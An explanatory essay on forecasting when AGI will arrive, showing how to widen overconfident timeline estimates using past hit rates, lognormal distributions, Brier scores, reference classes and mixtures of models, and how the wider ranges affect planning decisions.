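Suppose a forecaster had given Superhuman AI Researcher a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. She would raise this to 85% if she were sure that METR's estimate was about right, and keep it at 30% if she knew the estimate was wrong. If she thinks it has a 60% chance of being about right, her new probability should be 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 30% = 63%. This more than doubles her original probability, but raising it to 85% would mean treating METR's estimate as certain when METR itself calls it uncertain.

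## How to correct an arrival estimate for overconfidence

A forecaster can correct for overconfidence before AI arrives by checking how often ranges like hers have contained the truth. She then widens her own range by enough that those past ranges, widened the same way, would have contained the truth as often as forecasters expected. The arithmetic is simple, but the correction works only if results from quizzes, stock markets and AI benchmarks apply to an event that nobody has seen.

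### The argument from missing feedback

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a well-known case that nobody should be confident about when AI will arrive. His essay *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), the review of AI forecasting that MIRI published, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People become good at a kind of judgment by making it often and learning how each case turned out.
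2. Human-level AI will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody has had that practice.
3. Its arrival probably depends on new ideas, which are harder to foresee than steady engineering.
4. Many events could speed up or slow down AI research, and nobody knows which of them will happen.
5. Nobody should therefore be confident in any narrow span of dates.

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote that anyone with a gut feeling about when AI will arrive is "probably wrong". In 2013, Muehlhauser thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away (before 2043), or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away (after 2113).

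An example from mathematics supports the claim about new ideas. In the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert guessed that everyone in his audience would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that a certain number is transcendental. Mathematicians proved that the number is transcendental a few years later and proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, but the Riemann hypothesis was still unproven when Muehlhauser wrote.

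But it is no longer clear that AI depends mainly on ideas of this kind. Since 2010, developers have increased the computation they use to train the leading models four- to sixfold a year, and the models have improved fairly predictably with it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organization RAND, says the field's central disagreement is arguably whether more computation and data will be enough. Someone who thinks they will be enough can reasonably give a narrower range than someone who thinks a breakthrough is needed.

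Four of Muehlhauser's possible disruptions would delay AI: an end to the steady fall in the cost of computing, harder problems once researchers have solved the easy ones, a collapse of society, and a decision not to build it. Another four would speed it up: a breakthrough in neuroscience, technology that makes scientists more capable, quantum computing, and a "Sputnik moment" that starts a race. Because disruptions could move the date either way, they are a reason to widen a forecast at both ends.

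### Practice on nearer questions

Forecasters get no feedback on arrival dates, but every few months they can check their forecasts of benchmark scores, computing power and AI companies' revenue. The RAND review recommends tournaments on AI questions that resolve within six to 24 months, so that forecasters with good records can be given more weight on longer-range questions. It also warns that someone can be well calibrated on short-range, precise questions and badly calibrated on long-range, vague ones. Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers checked it. It synthesizes published work, so it adds no new data on how well calibration on short-range questions predicts calibration on long-range ones.

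There is very little data on whether people who are calibrated on short- and medium-term questions are also calibrated on long-term ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, suggested studying this. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers little help, since participants' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their views about 2100.

Muehlhauser is more hopeful, and writes in another essay, *Overconfident Pessimism*, that practice with feedback seems to reduce overconfidence in general. When a reader asked how anyone could know that it helps with long-term predictions, someone replied that no study seemed to have tested this, but that most people are so overconfident that anything that lowers their confidence should help. This argument is fair for beginners but weaker for a forecaster who is already calibrated on short questions, because she may no longer be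 overconfident in general. Her remaining problem is that she has never seen how large her errors are at twenty years, much as the St. Louis forecasters had never seen how often it rained away from the official gauge.

Studies of old technology forecasts suggest that errors grow with the time horizon. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and coworkers in which 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those reaching further. But we can't use these figures directly to correct a range, because a forecast that names a single year can fail however unsure the forecaster was.

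Short-term practice also helps with only part of an arrival estimate. Muehlhauser wanted a measure that improves predictably and would guarantee human-level AI once it reached a known value, but in 2013 he knew of none. The length of task that AI can complete comes closer than anything he had. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps faster since, so forecasters can check their estimates of the pace every few months. But they still disagree widely about how long a task AI must be able to complete before it counts as AGI, and they have no similar way to check those estimates.

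### Widening a range step by step

Nora's median estimate for the arrival of AGI is ten years from now, with an 80% range of five to twenty years. We assume her distribution is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed. A wait of less than half her median is then as likely as a wait of more than twice her median. This shape suits waiting times because they can't be negative and can turn out very long.

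The spread parameter, σ, is the standard deviation of that logarithm. It sets the width of the whole distribution. The correction has four steps:

1. Each end of Nora's range is a factor of two from her median, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693.
2. The middle 80% of a normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, so Nora is claiming that σ = 0.693 ÷ 1.28 = 0.54.
3. Now suppose that 80% ranges like hers have contained the truth only half the time. The middle 50% of a normal distribution extends only 0.674 standard deviations each way, so σ should be 0.693 ÷ 0.674 = 1.03.
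4. An honest 80% range then extends 1.28 × 1.03 = 1.32 each way on the logarithmic scale. That is a factor of 3.7, so the range runs from 2.7 to 37 years.

| | Nora's forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 3 years | 1% | 12% |
| Arrival within 5 years | 10% | 25% |
| Arrival within 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Arrival within 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Arrival after more than 40 years | 0.5% | 9% |
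| Median | 10 years | 10 years |
| Mean | 11.6 years | 17 years |

The hit rate of 50% is an assumption. *Overconfident Pessimism* quotes a review in which people's 80% ranges contain the truth 30 to 40% of the time, or nearly 60% when they think about each end separately. The financial executives' ranges contained it 36% of the time. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the hit rate.

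| Past hit rate of 80% ranges | σ | Corrected 80% range, in years | Within 3 years | After 40 years | Mean, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no correction) | 0.54 | 5 to 20 | 1% | 0.5% | 11.6 |
| 70% | 0.67 | 4.2 to 24 | 4% | 2% | 12.5 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 3.5 to 29 | 7% | 5% | 14 |
| 50% | 1.03 | 2.7 to 37 | 12% | 9% | 17 |
| 40% | 1.32 | 1.8 to 54 | 18% | 15% | 24 |
| 30% | 1.80 | 1 to 100 | 25% | 22% | 50 |

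A hit rate of 50% to 70% seems a sensible starting point for a careful forecaster who has considered both ends of her range. It could be lower for forecasts of AI decades ahead, because nobody has measured the hit rate for those.

### What the calculation assumes

The biggest assumption is that Nora's forecast resembles the estimates used to calculate the hit rate. Most of those were quiz answers or forecasts about the next year or so, and many of the people who made them had no training. She may be a better forecaster than they were, but her question is harder.

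The calculation also assumes that AGI will arrive eventually. If Nora thinks there is a 10% chance that it never will, she should multiply the other probabilities by 0.9. Her corrected median then rises from 10 to 11.5 years, and the chance that AGI takes more than 40 years or never comes rises from 9% to 18%. The chance that it arrives within three years falls only from 12% to 11%.

A good record on short-term AI questions would justify a smaller correction, though perhaps not much smaller. Nora's waiting time is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the time each doubling takes. If her errors about the two are independent, their variances add on the logarithmic scale. Her σ of 0.54 could consist of 0.30 for the pace and 0.45 for the distance, because

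0.30² + 0.45² = 0.54²

Suppose practice has made her calibrated about the pace, but her range for the distance is still too narrow by the same factor of 1.9 (1.03 ÷ 0.54). Her corrected σ is √(0.30² + 0.86²) = 0.91, which gives an 80% range of 3.1 to 32 years, only slightly narrower than 2.7 to 37. If the two figures were exchanged, so that the pace was the larger source of doubt, the range would be 3.9 to 25 years.

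For most forecasters, the distance to AGI is probably the larger source of uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 model estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation AGI might require. It bases that requirement partly on the computation done by the human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes in such estimates can move the model's dates by decades.

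The table also shows that overconfidence alone doesn't justify Muehlhauser's limits. Nora's corrected forecast gives an 86% chance of AGI within 30 years. Bringing that below 70% without moving her median would require a σ of 2.1, which corresponds to a hit rate of 26%, worse than the 30 to 40% in his own essay. His limits made more sense in 2013 because AI seemed further away. In three of the four expert surveys he cited, the median date was around 2050 or later, and a forecaster in 2013 with a median of 2050 would already have given less than 70% to the next 30 years. The 30-year limit also can't hold forever, because it would keep forecasts below 70% even on the day before AGI arrived.

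### Does overconfidence mean that AI is further off?

Forecasters' overconfidence doesn't imply that AI will take longer than they say, though people often conclude that it does. In Nora's example, the correction moves 30 percentage points of probability out of the period between years five and twenty, putting 15 before year five and 15 after year twenty. Arrival within three years becomes about nine times as likely as she had said.

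For someone who has to meet a deadline, the relevant figure is the chance that AGI arrives before it. Neither the mean nor the peak of the distribution summarizes the change well. The mean rises from 11.6 to 17 years, while the peak, which is the most likely moment of arrival, moves from 7.5 years to 3.5. Someone could therefore cite the mean to argue for a later date or the peak to argue for an earlier one. A few very long waits pull the mean upward. At a hit rate of 30%, the mean is 50 years, even though there is still an even chance that AGI arrives within ten.

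The inference is partly right when the forecast date is very early. If Nora had said one year instead of ten, with a range of six months to two years, the corrected range would run from about three months to nearly four years. Almost all the added time would be on the late side, because the early side has so little room, but the added probability would still be split evenly between the two sides.

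The same correction should worry people who think AGI is far away. Suppose a sceptic's median is 60 years and his 80% range is 40 to 90 years. His distribution gives AGI about a one in 4,000 chance of arriving within 20 years. If his 80% ranges also contain the true answer only half the time, the corrected chance is about one in 30.

Muehlhauser wrote *Overconfident Pessimism* about scientists he had met who agreed that the future is very hard to predict, then said confidently that some difficult technology was more than 50 years away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. Muehlhauser thinks Wright mistook his ignorance of how to build an aeroplane for evidence that building one was extremely hard. A collection of such stories can't show that pessimists are usually wrong, since it leaves out the ones who were right.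 But someone who admits to knowing little about the future can't consistently claim to know that AI won't come soon.

### Should people ignore the forecasts?

Another common reaction is that forecasts with such a poor record are worthless. The Brier score can test this. Take the question of whether AGI will arrive within 20 years. Nora says 90%, the corrected figure is 75%, and someone who ignores all forecasts might say 50%. If 75% is right, the expected scores are:

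| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50%, ignoring Nora | 0.25 |
| 90%, taking Nora at her word | 0.21 |
| 75%, correcting her | 0.19 |

Lower scores are better, so even the overconfident forecast beats saying 50%, which amounts to having no opinion. But when ranges like Nora's contain the true answer less than 40% of the time, using her forecast uncorrected is worse than saying 50%. The corrected forecast does better than 50% at every hit rate in the table.

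Corrected forecasts still differ. Another forecaster with a median of 50 years and the same corrected σ of 1.03 would give AGI a 12% chance of arriving within 15 years, while Nora gives it 65%. A government would have good reason to act differently depending on which forecast it believed.

It is also hard to act without an implicit forecast. A university that designs a four-year course for jobs AI might take over is relying on a guess about when that would happen, even if nobody there has written down a date.

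### Correcting the direction

So far the correction has assumed that past misses fell evenly on both sides. When they didn't, the median has to move too. Suppose that 100 past ranges like Nora's held the truth 50 times. The table shows how the correction depends on the other 50:

| Events before the range | Events after the range | Corrected median | Corrected 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 10 years | 2.7 to 37 years |
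| 45 | 5 | 5.5 years | 2 to 15 years |
| 5 | 45 | 18 years | 6.6 to 49 years |

The figures in each row come from the lognormal distribution that puts that row's shares of cases before five years and after twenty. The hit rate is 50% in all three rows, but the largest median is more than three times the smallest. A forecaster who knows only that people are overconfident cannot tell which row to use.

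The evidence conflicts on whether AI forecasts tend to underestimate or overestimate progress. Recent forecasts of benchmarks and revenue were mostly too low, but the famous early predictions of human-level AI gave dates that were too early. The recent misses are also closely related, so they count as only a few independent tests.

One way to allow for a thin record is to apply only part of the apparent bias. If forecasters' true biases have variance v on the logarithmic scale, single questions add random errors with variance e, and there are n independent questions, the share to apply is

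v ÷ (v + e/n)

Suppose milestones have taken 60% as long to arrive as Nora expected. With illustrative values of v = 0.09 and e = 0.36, two independent questions justify applying a third of the correction, which lowers her median from 10 years to 8.4. Twenty would justify applying five-sixths, which would lower her median to 6.5 years.

Even a well-established bias in forecasts of benchmark scores may not carry over to forecasts of AGI. The best models' scores on the MMLU exam rose from about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% by 2024, close to the level of human experts, and AGI did not follow. A forecaster who underestimated that rise should expect faster progress on tests, which makes her AGI date earlier. But perhaps she should also conclude that passing such tests is less progress toward AGI than she had thought, which makes the date later.

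### Several models and reference classes

Nora can also widen her forecast by admitting that her model of AI progress may be wrong. The RAND review describes several views of how AGI might come about. If larger versions of today's systems are enough, AGI could arrive between the late 2020s and early 2030s. If it also needs some new designs, the mid-2030s or 2040s are more likely, and if it needs a different approach altogether, the 2050s or later.

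Suppose she represents these views by medians of 4, 13 and 35 years, each with an 80% range from half to twice the median, and gives them weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. Averaging the probabilities for each year gives a median of just under 10 years and an 80% range of about 2.8 to 37 years. This nearly matches the range she got from a hit rate of 50%. The match is a coincidence, but the example shows that someone can reach a suitably wide range by taking rival views seriously, without statistics on other people's mistakes.

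The weights also affect the date. If she gave the three views 60%, 30% and 10%, her median would fall to about six years. Choosing those weights would be a judgment about how AI works, and evidence of overconfidence could not support or undermine it.

If the forecaster has already mixed the models, she shouldn't also widen the result by the full amount. Doing both would produce an 80% range from ten months to about 120 years. Past hit rates come mostly from people who did not allow for several models, so a forecaster who has done so needs a smaller correction, or none.

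Disagreement within a group is a poor guide to how wide the range should be. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), participants estimated when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 42% over the tournament, while the spread of the experts' dates roughly tripled. Both groups took part in the same tournament, so at least one of these changes reflects how the group worked more than how much its members knew.

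Reference classes bring in information from outside the models. A simple one treats each year of AI research as an attempt that might have succeeded. If the yearly chance of success is constant but completely unknown, then after n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Researchers held the field's founding workshop in 1956, so by 2026 there had been 70 years without AGI. The formula gives a 12% chance of success in the next ten years and 22% in the next twenty. Starting the count in 2012, when the current approach based on large neural networks took off, gives 40% in the next ten years. The starting date matters so much because the formula uses no other information about AI. The formula also counts a year of research in 1960 the same as a year of research now, even though research now has vastly more money and computing power.

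Nora might give the longer count a quarter of the weight and her own forecast the rest. Her chance of AGI within ten years would then be 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 12% ≈ 41%, and her median would move later. The field's slow history is a legitimate reason to expect AGI later than she first said, but a reference class of successful technology booms could have moved her median earlier.

### The cost of widening too far

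A forecaster who corrects too much discards real knowledge. If Nora was already calibrated, her 90% chance of AGI within 20 years was right and the "corrected" 75% is wrong. The correction makes her expected Brier score worse by 0.15² = 0.0225, the same amount it would worsen if 75% were right and she stayed at 90%. Lowering the Canadian intelligence analysts' confidence would also have made their good forecasts worse.

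The same correction factor won't work for every forecaster. Stretching Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August 2026 ranges for Automated Coder by the factor of 1.9 in Nora's example would move Kokotajlo's latest date from 2030 to 2036, which is a useful warning. It would move Lifland's from 2070 to about 2470, which is absurd, because Lifland had evidently already allowed for a great deal of uncertainty.

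Too wide a range can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a safety measure is useful only if AGI arrives within three years, and it costs 5% of the loss it would prevent. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival in that time is above 5%. The chance is 1% under Nora's own forecast, 4% if her hit rate is 70%, and 7% if her hit rate is 60%, so only the last would justify buying the measure. The decision depends on a hit rate that nobody has measured, and assuming a low one "to be safe" amounts to deciding to buy.

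*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how this dispute affects governments. Those who want to prepare for early AGI say that being caught unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. Their critics answer that almost any expense looks justified if someone mentions a small chance of catastrophe. Early rules could also favor large companies that can afford to comply, and could discourage research whose benefits nobody will ever be able to measure. A wide distribution strengthens the case for early preparation because it gives more weight to early dates. People can easily abuse it to make that case, so a forecaster should widen a distribution only as far as some record or rival model supports.

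At the extreme, a range wide enough to cover every date rules out no plan and recommends none.

### Plans that need one date

A wide distribution is worst for plans that work only if AGI arrives at a particular time. If a plan requires AGI to arrive between eight and twelve years from now, the chance of that is 29% on Nora's original forecast and 16% after the correction, even though her median is still exactly in the middle of that period.

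The correction can also change which plan is better. For example, one plan might work perfectly if AGI arrives between five and twenty years from now and fail otherwise, while another is 65% as effective whatever the date. Nora's original forecast gives that window an 80% probability, so the first plan is better on average. The correction lowers the probability to 50%, which makes the second plan better.

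The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to 2027 on thezvi. He gives a somewhat less than 50% chance that an AI able to take over AI research will arrive that year, and thinks some people have begun to treat this as the expected outcome. He writes that a plan is bad if it assumes there will be more time, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

Some preparations are useful for almost any AGI arrival date. The RAND review lists technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, and ways to track their progress. Other policies depend on the date. Strict near-term safety requirements make most sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes most sense if it is far away. The review recommends deciding in advance what evidence would justify reconsidering such policies, such as AI completing several-week software projects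 without help. It doesn't recommend automatic responses, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without causing any dramatic change in policy.

Waiting for evidence works only if there is time to act on it. Retraining programs and better unemployment insurance can take years of legislation and administrative work. If a government needs five years to set them up and starts now, Nora's corrected forecast gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives before they are ready, compared with 10% under her original one. If it waits five years before starting, the chance is 50% under both forecasts.
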